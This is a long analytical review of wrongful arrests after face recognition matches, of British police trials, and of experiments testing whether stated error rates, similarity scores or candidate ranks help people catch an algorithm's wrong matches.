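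Clearview AI, which sells face search software, requires its customers by contract to verify matches. A Louisiana agency had acknowledged in its contract that officers "must conduct further research" to do so. Police there still obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based only on a wrong match, Wessler reports, though Reid had never been to Louisiana. *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, a commentary in the trade publication Biometric Update, argues that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect.

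The ACLU argues that an officer who obeys the warning and carries out "further investigation" can still go wrong by putting the match in a photo lineup if the match is only a lookalike. Police usually surround the suspect's photo with five "fillers", pictures of people who resemble the suspect. The software picked the suspect for resembling the culprit, while the fillers were picked for resembling the suspect, so even an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told the Post.

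Suppose, as a made-up example, that witnesses pick the culprit from a six-photo lineup 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, witnesses might pick each photo 10% of the time. Witnesses are then six times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty, so a pick raises the chance that the match is right from 50% to about 86%. If an innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 50% of the time, a pick raises that chance only to about 55%, though the witness can sound just as certain.

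According to the ACLU's complaint, more than half of the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the US involved a witness who picked the wrongly matched person from a photo array. After Woodruff's arrest, Detroit's police chief conceded that going straight from a match to a lineup can "taint" the lineup. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup identification.

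Both explanations fit some of the cases. Reid's arrest supports the agencies' explanation, because officers skipped the investigation that their contract required. The Detroit cases support the ACLU's, because officers there followed the matches with lineups, which misled them. The order in Jacksonville Beach called for "the agency's own identity determination" without specifying how to make one, and an officer could reasonably think that a lineup qualified.

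Dillon's case fits neither explanation well. According to the complaint, O'Connell ordered a search of plate readers, which did not depend on Dillon's face. The search did not support the match, and he went ahead. That result alone was weak evidence against the match, because a suspect can avoid the readers or travel in another car. But together with the scar, the distance and the regular customer, it called for at least one more check before an arrest. A rule requiring further investigation does not stop an officer from disregarding what he finds.

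Wessler concludes that warnings don't work and that police should not have the technology. He acknowledges that nobody knows why the warnings fail, and lists bias towards computer output, poor training, pressure to close cases and racism among the possible reasons. The cases don't show which of these were responsible. They also can't show whether an error rate would have worked better than a general warning, since none of the officers is known to have been given an error rate.

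### How common are these arrests?

The Washington Post made the broadest attempt to learn how American police use face recognition matches. Its reporters used contracts, press reports and records requests to identify 75 departments with the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. The records of 17 departments lacked the detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy.

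These figures show that the practice extends beyond a few careless forces. A department counted if it had made even one arrest without corroboration, so the figures do not mean that two-thirds of arrests after a match lacked it. The 23 departments were also those that kept detailed records and were willing to share them, so less careful ones may be missing. An uncorroborated arrest may still be correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four, and when the Post reported, one had ended in a guilty plea and three were pending.

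The Post counted eight wrongful arrests, including that of Jason Vernau, whom the software had identified correctly. He was the man in the bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. The ACLU's list, which does not include him, had at least seven cases in April 2024 and 15 by 10 June 2026, the date of the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The most recent addition was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail after a search by the Jacksonville sheriff's office.

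The true number is probably higher, because police and prosecutors rarely disclose that they used face recognition. At the time of the Post's report, only seven states explicitly required them to. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, and Gatlin's took more than three. An innocent person who pleaded guilty without learning about the search would not be counted.

Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not show whether officers trust matches too much, because that also depends on how many wrong matches they received. Suppose American officers had wrongly arrested 15 people. If they had received 30 wrong matches, they would have acted on half of them. If they had received 15,000, they would have acted on one in 1,000, and the warnings might be working well. The list would include only cases where the checks failed. When an officer rules out a candidate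 because of a missing tattoo, there is no lawsuit and usually no record.

### Trials that counted rejected matches

Researchers counted rejections during two British trials of live face recognition. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes six deployments that the researchers watched from start to finish. The watchlists held about 300 to 2,400 people, and officers compared the two images in each match before deciding whether to stop anyone.

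The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers judged 26 of them (62%) credible enough to act on. They lost four of the matched people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had identified eight of those 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

| Deployment | Matches | Judged credible | Confirmed right | Confirmed wrong | Lost in crowd | Rejected |
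|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 8 | 14 | 4 | 16 |

Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected, so some of those matches may have been right. If all 16 were wrong and the four people lost in the crowd were correctly matched, officers accepted 14 of 30 wrong matches, or 47%. Any other assumption gives a higher share, so this is the most favourable estimate for the officers. The software was right about at least eight people, whose matches were confirmed, and may have been right about some of the 20 whose identities nobody checked.

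The officers had heard at every briefing that an alert alone was never enough to establish identity. Some briefings also praised the software, which one officer called "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The officers accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong. They rejected the eighth and 15 of the next 34. Of the 15 later stops that ended in an identity check, seven were based on correct matches. The officers may have learned from the mistakes, but Fussey and Murray caution that watchlists, locations and equipment changed at the same time.

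Fussey and Murray also found a "presumption to intervene". When officers in the control van disagreed about a match, they sent someone to stop the person. At the last trial, officers in the street received matches on handheld devices and made five stops on their own judgement. Two of the matches were correct. The other three were wrong, and the control room had already rejected them. Adding a second reviewer can therefore weaken a check if either reviewer can act on a match without the other's agreement.

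The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings when they came out (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The force had earlier declined an offer to respond to a draft.

South Wales Police officers rejected matches much more readily. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes, 2021) gives figures for deployments between May 2017 and March 2018. Around the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, the software produced 2,632 alerts, largely because many of the watchlist photos were poor. Operators judged 78 of them (3%) credible. At the force's other events, they accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30%), with rates for individual events ranging from 0% to 100%. The figures don't include identity checks, so they don't show how many of the accepted alerts were right.

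Operators in Cardiff seem to have learned to distrust the system because it produced so many obviously bad alerts, and one whose van produced few correct alerts became visibly more sceptical. Officers in London could wait hours for an alert. Fussey, Davies and Innes suggest that after such a wait officers welcome an alert as a call to action, which may make them more likely to stop the person. That is their interpretation, and the two trials also differed in their photos, watchlists and procedures.

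Similarity scores influenced operators in both places. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the scores and look at the faces, but operators often read high scores aloud. In London, several times a high score settled the decision to stop someone. The scores did carry some information. In the four London deployments with recorded scores, all nine matches that identity checks disproved scored 0.60 or less, while six of the eight confirmed matches scored 0.61 or more. These officers saw several scores in a day and could notice an unusual one, whereas O'Connell had one number and nothing to compare it with.

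## Do people comparing faces rely less on an algorithm when told its error rate?

In an experiment, researchers know which matches are wrong, can count how many of them people reject, and can choose what to tell people about the system's accuracy, none of which is possible with police records. The experiments so far, nearly all with untrained volunteers who compared pairs of faces, suggest that people follow an algorithm slightly less when told its accuracy is low, but give little sign that this information helps them spot its mistakes. The results also depend on whether researchers measured how much people said they trusted the system, how often they followed it, or how many of its mistakes they caught.

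### How strongly a label sways people

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, told students that most of the labels shown with pairs of faces were right and some were wrong, but not how many. Three groups of 30 students each judged 210 pairs, of which 195 showed the same person twice and 15 showed two people. The on-screen label for each pair was "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest.

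Fysh and Bindemann told the first group of students to ignore the labels. The students still judged same-person pairs correctly 81% of the time when the label was right and only 72% when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, the figures were 69% and 61%. The researchers told the second group to check each pair carefully before answering, which is roughly the instruction in police warnings to officers. This group's accuracy on same-person pairs was 85% with right labels and 66% with wrong ones. On pairs of different people, it was 70% and 48%, so the group accepted about half of the false "same" labels.

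The third group saw no wrong labels in the first two-thirds of the session, and during the first third they also learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the final third, wrong labels lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and by 39 points on pairs of different people. The 39-point figure is rough because each student saw only one false "same" label. But this group did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs than the group that had tried to ignore the labels. This matters because a good system also gives its users long runs of correct labels.

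In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how labelling pairs of faces "same" or "different" affects people's sensitivity (how well they tell matches from non-matches) and criterion (how reluctant they are to answer "same"). They analysed the answers of 343 paid volunteers, who each rated 12 pairs on a seven-point scale from certain the faces showed different people to certain they showed the same person. One group saw no labels. The others saw a label on each pair and believed that it came from a computer or from another person. The labels were right half the time, and the volunteers were given no accuracy figure.

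Volunteers mistook 25% of the different-person pairs for the same person when the label was "same", and 17% when it was "different". They required less resemblance to call two faces the same person when the label was "same" (their criterion was 0.22 lower), but their ability to tell faces apart (sensitivity) did not change measurably.

Of the volunteers whose labels supposedly came from a person, 18% said they did not trust people to make identifications. Only 8% of those whose labels supposedly came from a computer said the same of computers. The two kinds of label still had almost exactly the same influence, so stated distrust was a poor guide to how much the labels swayed people.

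### Stated accuracy and trust

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, told 334 of their 497 participants that a computer's labels were correct either 65% or 95% of the time. The labels were actually right half the time in both groups. These participants judged 12 pairs in which a digital mask covered the lower part of one face, and the stated accuracy stayed on the screen beside every pair. The researchers excluded anyone who could not pick out the stated figure before starting. The other 163 participants saw unmasked faces without labels.

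At the start, 69% of the people in both label groups said they would trust an algorithm to identify someone. By the end, this had fallen to 53% in the 95% group and 45% in the 65% group, although nobody had learned whether any answer was right. Among the participants without labels, the share who would trust another person to identify someone also fell, from 77% to 68%, so people may have lost trust partly because they found the task hard.

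Barragan and colleagues asked people afterwards how accurate the algorithm had been, and most gave answers close to the figure they had read. So the stated accuracy did shape people's beliefs, even after they had seen 12 labels that were no more accurate than chance.

People can believe a system's stated accuracy without planning to follow its verdicts. Carragher and colleagues told 160 people several times that a simulated system would be right on 95% of pairs, then asked how accurate they themselves would be with its help. The average prediction was 81.5%, and 79% of participants expected to do worse than the system, although any of them could have scored 95% by copying its verdicts. Carragher and colleagues suggest that participants may have known they would overrule correct verdicts. On average, participants also underestimated how well they would do, as their mean accuracy with the system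 was 91.3%.

Some participants changed their minds about the system after using it. Beforehand, 30 of the 160 said they did not trust it to help them, but 14 of those 30 later said it had helped. Only six of the 130 who had trusted it said it had not helped. Participants received no feedback, so they could judge the system only by comparing its answers with their own impressions of the faces.

### Stated accuracy and how often people follow the system

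Barragan and colleagues conclude that making people aware of errors reduces the influence of labels. They base this on the difference in criterion between "same" and "different" labels, which was 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group. The difference was 0.45 in an earlier study that used the same masked faces but gave no accuracy figure.

The table shows how often people in each group took two different people for the same person.

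| Accuracy figure on screen | With a false "same" label | With a correct "different" label | Gap in criterion between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 people) | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| 65% (162 people) | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |
| 95% (172 people) | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |

People who saw an accuracy figure accepted nearly as many false matches as people who did not. The labels influenced them less mainly because these people more often went against correct "different" labels. On same-person pairs, the labels changed the share of "same" answers by 6 or 7 points in all three groups. Overall accuracy was also about the same, between 63% and 70% for every combination of group and label. For a police force worried about false matches, a drop from 33% to 29% or 32% would be a small benefit from a warning, and with only 50 people in the first group, the drop could be due to chance.

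The comparison with no figure also spans two studies, and Barragan and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see a figure or not. The second study had a larger sample and an extra comprehension test, so something other than the figure could have weakened the labels' influence. Of the two gaps, only the 65% group's was significantly smaller than 0.45. The researchers did randomly assign people to see 65% or 95%, but the difference between those groups in the labels' effect on ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

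The gaps were also far smaller than the stated figures would justify. Suppose that same-person and different-person pairs are equally common and that a label is right with probability a, whatever the faces look like. Someone who believes this and wants to make as few errors as possible should have a gap between their two criteria of

gap = 2 ln[a / (1 − a)] / d′,

where d′ is the person's sensitivity, which was about 1 for these participants. The gap should then be about 1.2 for labels that are right 65% of the time and about 5.9 for labels that are right 95% of the time. In the second case, the person would go along with almost every label.

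The formula, run backwards, gives the accuracy that people's behaviour implied. The 65% group weighted the labels as if they were about 52% accurate, and the 95% group as if they were about 53% accurate. People who had seen no figure behaved as if the labels were about 55% accurate. The true accuracy was 50%, close to all three. Participants may have sensed that the labels were poor, or they may give little weight to any label when they can see the faces. Either way, they treated an algorithm said to err on 5% of pairs much like one said to err on 35%.

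Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used the verdicts of a real algorithm, which were right for 92.7% of the pairs of faces. In their first experiment, 94 participants, mostly students in Germany, each judged four sets of 48 pairs. They judged one set without verdicts and the other three with what they believed were three different algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. Because every participant went through all four conditions, differences in skill between groups could not distort the comparison.

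Participants did best when the algorithm's accuracy was unknown, a result the paper highlights in its abstract, but the advantage over the 95% condition was tiny and could easily be chance (p = 0.84). None of the differences between the three conditions in which participants saw the algorithm's verdicts was significant. Of these, only the 70% condition failed to produce significantly better performance than working without help. Some people may have discounted a good algorithm because they had heard it was a poor one, which could explain this result, but the direct comparison between the 70% and 95% conditions does not confirm it (p = 0.23).

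*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) comes closest to comparing people who were told a system's true accuracy with people who weren't. Participants recruited online in Britain first judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 more. For the second set, some saw the verdicts of a system that was right on 92.9% of pairs, and others saw the verdicts of one that was right on 54.8%. In one experiment, participants knew the exact figure. In a repeat with new participants, they knew only that the system would be right on "most" trials. Each group had 45 to 52 people.

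| System's accuracy | Did participants know the figure? | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | Yes | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | No | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Yes | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | No | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The good system raised accuracy by about seven points in both experiments, and the bad one made almost no difference in either. Carragher and Hancock had instead predicted that people who knew the figure would gain more from the good system, and that people who did not know it would suffer from the bad one. Groups of this size could miss a small effect, and people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Still, the results are so alike that a large effect of knowing the figure seems unlikely.

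People who did not know that one system was barely better than chance still avoided being misled by it. If they had accepted its verdicts, their accuracy would have dropped to about 55%. Carragher and Hancock infer that users can judge a system's quality to some degree from the mistakes they notice. The participants may still have used the weak system, since someone who deferred to it only when guessing would gain about as often as they lost, and their total score would stay about the same.

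### Overruling a system that is known to be accurate

People who know that a system is right on more than 90% of face pairs do better with its help, but they still do worse than the system alone because they overrule too many of its correct answers.

In a study by Hua and colleagues, 129 participants compared pairs of faces with help from a system they knew would be right 92.3% of the time. They saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, answered, saw the system's verdict and then answered again without another look at the faces. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's.

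Judging from the published counts, the system contradicted participants on about a third of the pairs and was right in roughly nine out of ten of those disagreements, but participants switched to its answer only about half the time. They switched on 17.7% of all pairs after seeing the faces for two seconds and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten, although the system's stated accuracy was the same throughout. They probably switched more after the shorter look because their first answers were worse, which gave them more mistakes to correct.

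Results were similar when other groups were told their system's true accuracy. Carragher and Hancock's first group knew their system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and with its help their own accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%. In the study by Carragher and colleagues, participants improved from 82.2% to 91.3% with a system that was right 95% of the time. In both cases, the average person would have scored higher by accepting every one of the system's verdicts.

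Everyone in these three experiments saw the figure, so the experiments cannot show whether knowing it changed how much people relied on the system. People who had read an accurate figure still overruled many of the system's correct verdicts, even in the two studies that included only participants who remembered it. Relying on the system even less would have made their overall results worse in these settings.

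### Catching the verdicts that are wrong

Reviewers can become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the system's errors, which is what they are there to do. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the system was wrong on six of the 78 pairs, and participants abandoned many correct answers on those six pairs after seeing its verdict. Their accuracy on these pairs fell by 31% of its initial value when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had seen them for two or five.

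Participants who were more confident in their own answers switched to the system's answer less often, whether the system was right or wrong. Those who had been guessing switched on 30% of pairs when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. These shares include pairs on which the person and the system already agreed. When they disagreed, people switched about half the time if the system was right and roughly two times in five if it was wrong. People therefore distinguished only weakly between the system's right and wrong answers, though they might have done better if they could have looked at the faces again.

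Kokje and colleagues' participants had unlimited time to compare the faces, but they still did 19.3% better when the algorithm was right than when it was wrong. Part of that difference may come from the faces themselves, because the wrong verdicts were errors the algorithm had really made, and people tend to misjudge the same pairs.

Their data contain the best hint that stating an algorithm's accuracy affects how often people catch its errors. When the algorithm was wrong, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high in the 70% condition as in the 95% condition. When it was right, their odds were about 17% lower in the 70% condition. The effect of stated accuracy differed significantly between right and wrong verdicts (p = 0.019), but neither of the two differences in odds was significant by itself after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the pattern is real,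 participants in the 70% condition seem to have been more reluctant to follow the algorithm rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

Not disclosing the accuracy looks slightly better on the same measure. The odds of catching a wrong verdict were about 1.5 times as high as in the 95% condition, with almost no loss on correct verdicts. This is the strongest evidence for withholding the accuracy, but again the difference was not significant by itself, and it is based on 14 pairs of faces.

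In their final experiment, Carragher and Hancock tried to make the system's errors easy to catch. Participants knew the system was right on 90.5% of pairs, making eight mistakes in 84. For one group, the mistakes were on pairs that about 96% of people judge correctly without help. Someone who caught about 96% of those mistakes and accepted the system's other answers would have scored over 99%. The group averaged 82.9%. A second group, whose system made its mistakes on the pairs people find hardest, scored about the same, at 83.1%.

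Accuracy on the easy pairs also fell when the system's verdict was wrong, even though participants knew it sometimes made mistakes and had been told to correct it when they thought it had. Knowing the error rate did not always stop people from accepting an obvious error. Accuracy fell further on the hard pairs, where people were presumably less sure of themselves.

People who distrust a face-matching system may resist its errors better but gain less from using it overall. In the study by Carragher and colleagues, each participant saw two wrong verdicts. People who had said beforehand that they trusted the system judged an average of 1.06 of those two pairs correctly, and people who did not trust it judged 1.33 correctly. Without the system's verdicts, both groups got about 1.55 out of two right on pairs of this kind. The median overall improvement was 6.25 percentage points for the distrustful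 group and 10 for the trusting group.

This comparison was exploratory, with only 30 people in the distrustful group, and the researchers did not assign trust at random. It still suggests that making reviewers more sceptical could cut the false matches they accept without reducing their total errors.

Reviewers can also reach the same total score in very different ways, and an employer looking only at the scores could not tell them apart. In the same study, 37 people scored exactly 95%, the same as the system. Eight of them accepted every verdict. Another eight corrected both of the system's mistakes but overruled two correct verdicts. The other 21 must have corrected one mistake and introduced one of their own.

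Fifteen of the 160 participants scored 100%, better than the algorithm alone, by catching both of its errors and accepting all 38 of its correct verdicts. They had been slightly better than average at matching faces without help, and high scorers in general tended to trust the system more. Everyone was given the same accuracy figure, so the figure alone cannot explain their success.

### How far the results apply to real reviewers

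Although these studies had many participants, they provide limited evidence on how well people catch a system's mistakes, because they included few mistakes. Hua and colleagues collected 774 responses to wrong verdicts, but all of them concerned the same six pairs of faces. Carragher and colleagues used four such pairs, and each person saw two of them with the wrong verdict. Adding participants would improve the estimate of how people react to those faces, but would not show whether they react the same way to others. The shortage is hard to avoid, because a system that is right 95% of the time makes only two mistakes in 40 pairs. Researchers can include more mistakes by making the system less accurate, as Barragan and colleagues did, but hardly anyone would buy such a system.

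Most of the wrong verdicts were also artificial. The algorithm behind Hua and colleagues' system had classified all 78 pairs correctly, so they reversed its verdict on six pairs where it had come closest to a mistake. Carragher and Hancock did much the same in their first four experiments. According to Barragan and colleagues, a modern commercial algorithm would classify every pair in their studies correctly. The false matches that reach a real reviewer are likely to be closer lookalikes, so these experiments may overstate how many errors people would catch in practice.

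The participants were students, people recruited online and volunteers at a biometrics test centre. Professional experience may matter less than expected. In earlier research, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Specialist forensic examiners do perform better. However, an officer who works with one system for years learns things about it that nobody could learn in a 20-minute session.

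Participants' mistakes had no consequences for anyone. Kokje and colleagues suspect that people in such experiments agree with an algorithm too readily because they have little reason to look harder, and they cite early evidence that incentives reduce over-reliance. But real incentives do not always encourage caution. A detective with an unsolved case has a reason to want the match to be right, and no experiment described here reproduced that pressure.

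Participants in several of these experiments were also unusually well informed about the algorithm's accuracy. Barragan and colleagues kept the accuracy figure on the screen throughout, and Carragher and Hancock excluded participants who could not recall it at the end. A figure that officers hear once in a training course would probably have less effect than one they can see beside every match.

Finally, the experiments that stated an accuracy used equal or nearly equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, whereas at a passport gate almost everyone is who they claim to be. In Kokje and colleagues' second experiment, 78 people judged sets in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. The researchers told them neither these shares nor the algorithm's accuracy. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the sets, but people leaned towards answering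 "same" when different-person pairs were rare. Mueller and colleagues found a similar tendency when 10% of the pairs showed different people and participants knew it. When impostors are that rare, leaning towards "same" reduces total accuracy only slightly, but each mistake it causes lets an impostor through.

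## Does a score or rank on each match help reviewers find the wrong ones?

In the experiments so far, people who saw real similarity scores were no better at catching an algorithm's mistakes, and random scores changed how alike two faces seemed to people. Scores could still be more useful than an overall error rate, which gives a reviewer no reason to doubt one match more than another. If wrong matches tend to score lower than correct ones, a reviewer could accept the high-scoring matches and spend time on the rest.

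### How much a score can reveal

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software shows how informative scores can be when the photos are good. If the person sought is in the database in half of all searches, the laboratory's results imply that a top candidate who scores above 0.85 is the right person 99.8% of the time. That falls to about 39% for scores between 0.80 and 0.85, and to about 5% for scores between 0.75 and 0.80. An officer who knew these figures could accept nearly every top candidate who scores above 0.85 and reject nearly every one who scores between 0.75 and 0.80.

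Officers rarely have such figures, and they can't borrow them from another product because each has its own scale. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by US scientific advisers, notes that no standards govern similarity scores. A low score can also come from either a photo of a different person or a bad photo of the right one.

### Real scores in face-matching experiments

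Mueller and colleagues gave 54 Londoners an algorithm's similarity scores and another 56 only its verdicts, "match" or "mismatch". Everyone rated 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed two different people. They rated each pair first on their own and then with the algorithm's output. The researchers rescaled the scores so that anything above 0.5 was a match, and explained this to the participants who saw the scores.

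Both kinds of output improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by almost the same amount. But people who saw scores were less inclined to answer "match", so they were less likely to accept a mismatched pair. The two groups already differed in this way in the ratings they gave before seeing the algorithm's output on a pair. The difference appeared within the first 40 pairs, so the other group had probably learned to expect matches from a long run of "match" verdicts.

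People also interpreted the scores sensibly, changing their ratings a lot when a score was far from 0.5 and little when it was close. People who saw only verdicts changed their ratings just as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, which left them overconfident about the borderline ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend giving operators scores instead of verdicts.

These experiments are the best evidence in favour of scores, but the algorithm classified all 160 pairs correctly, so participants had no wrong verdicts to catch. The two groups also took part in separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

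In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 75 people in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs they saw only the algorithm's verdict, and for the other half they also saw a similarity percentage. Six verdicts in each half were wrong.

The percentages improved performance by about 1%, and all of the gain came from pairs where the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were about 27% lower with a percentage than without one, though this difference was not statistically significant. The percentages also made people more certain of their answers, by about the same amount whether the verdict was right or wrong.

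The scores did give some indication of which verdicts were wrong. The algorithm called a pair a match if the similarity was at least 60%, and most of its wrong verdicts had scores close to that cut-off. Anyone who treated scores around 60% as doubtful would have rechecked most of the errors, along with some correct verdicts. But to recognize a score of 62% as borderline, a reviewer has to know the cut-off and think about it.

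Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score next to a verdict makes people more confident in the verdict, while a score alone prompts them to judge for themselves. That would explain why their results differ from Mueller's. It also fits an earlier experiment in which Carragher and Hancock added a score to each verdict and, according to both later papers, found no benefit. No experiment has tested this explanation by comparing a score alone with a score and a verdict when the algorithm makes mistakes.

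In a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) used many more wrong labels. Thirty-six people judged one set of face pairs with labels only and another with labels and dissimilarity scores, where a higher score means the faces are less alike. Ng wrongly labelled half of the same-person pairs "different". On those pairs, people were right 57% of the time without scores and 55% with them. On correctly labelled pairs, they were right about 85% of the time either way.

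Participants also rated how much they trusted each label, from 0 to 100. They gave correct labels an average of nearly 70 and wrong ones about 46, again with almost no difference between the two sets. They already had some idea of which labels to doubt, and the scores did not improve it.

This may be partly because Ng put the wrong labels on the same-person pairs that the algorithm had rated least alike, so the scores tended to support the mistakes. The same thing can happen outside the laboratory, since a system's verdict and its score come from one comparison of the same two photos. A reviewer who checks the verdict against the score therefore has no second source. Every wrong label in Ng's experiment was "different", so it did not test false matches, the kind of error behind the wrongful arrests.

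### Scores assigned at random

A reviewer who sees a score may be unable to ignore it while comparing the faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested this with 149 American adults who played forensic face examiners. Each participant saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and photos of three men that face recognition software had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the men through an online image search and presumed them all innocent. For each participant, they randomly assigned the men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

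Participants rated how similar each man looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then chose one of them or "none of them".

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The meaningless scores moved the similarity ratings by a full point but had no detectable effect on whom people chose. The study does not explain why. Participants may have chosen by comparing the faces again, or the effect on choices may have been too small to detect among the 110 people who chose somebody. Many participants were also paying little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item memory check, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

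The effect on the ratings matters even if choices stay the same. An investigator might report that the software gave a man a high score and that an officer who compared the photos also found them very similar. If the officer had seen the score, the officer's judgment partly reflects it, so the two findings are not independent evidence.

Only 24.8% of participants correctly answered that none of the men was the robber. All three scores were high, which may have led participants to think one of the men had to be guilty, much as "a 93% match" sounded conclusive in Robert Dillon's case. The study can't show whether the scores had this effect, because it had no comparison group that saw the same faces without them.

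In a second task, the same people saw three other innocent men with random biographical details instead of scores. They most often picked the man who supposedly had convictions for similar crimes. Police who search custody photos may see both a score and a criminal record, so hiding only the score would leave another source of bias.

### Ranked lists and trained staff

Many systems also rank their candidates, and the British police software nearly always ranked the right person first if that person was in the database. But some candidate is ranked first even when the right person is missing, so rank doesn't help reviewers decide whether the list contains the right person.

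Trained examiners rely on rank even when it is misleading. Automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS) search a database and list prints that resemble one from a crime scene. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 altered lists, a total of 55,200 comparisons, into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print.

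Examiners were more likely to make a false identification near the top of a list, even when the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Stewart and Kukucka add that examiners spent longer on whichever print was first. The examiners were professionals who believed they were doing real work, unlike the volunteers in most face-matching experiments. The fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* is considering removing scores and shuffling its lists for similar reasons.

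Candidate lists are very hard to judge by eye, so examiners have good reason to want a rank or score. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian passport office, who use such lists to catch people applying under a false name. Each list contained eight faces the software had picked from more than a million passport photos, and half of the lists included an older photo of the applicant. The researchers shuffled the faces so their order gave no clue to the right answer, and allowed 18 seconds per list.

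| Group | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained people | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%, more than the average passport officer. Officers with longer service did no better than newer ones. The specialists missed the right person about as often as everyone else, but they chose a wrong person much less often. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill in a police search. However, seven specialists are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the test doesn't show whether it came from training or natural ability.

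White and colleagues also note that software searching a million faces can find much closer lookalikes than a researcher could find by hand, so its wrong candidates are unusually hard to reject. The applicants' photos were taken several years apart, which also made the right person harder to recognise.

An algorithm can still influence specialists. In another of Ng's experiments, 28 professionals, most of them facial examiners, and 28 novices judged 40 pairs of faces. They answered first without help, then again after seeing a "same" or "different" label. Half of the labels were wrong, and none came with a score. The professionals were right on 95% of pairs with correct labels but only 72% of those with wrong labels. The novices were right on 88% and 68%. The professionals' advantage was statistically significant only when the label was correct.

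The professionals had rated their trust in the labels 16 or 17 points lower than the novices did, on a scale of 0 to 100, yet a wrong label reduced their accuracy at least as much as it reduced the novices'.

### What a score would need to guide discounting

A score can guide a reviewer only after someone has worked out how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists do this by converting the score into a likelihood ratio. They collect many pairs of photos of people whose identities they know, run them through the software, and compare how often each score occurs in same-person and different-person pairs. If 2% of same-person pairs and 0.1% of different-person pairs score around 93, a score of 93 has a likelihood ratio of 20. The conversion is well calibrated if scores given a ratio of 20 are in fact 20 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs.

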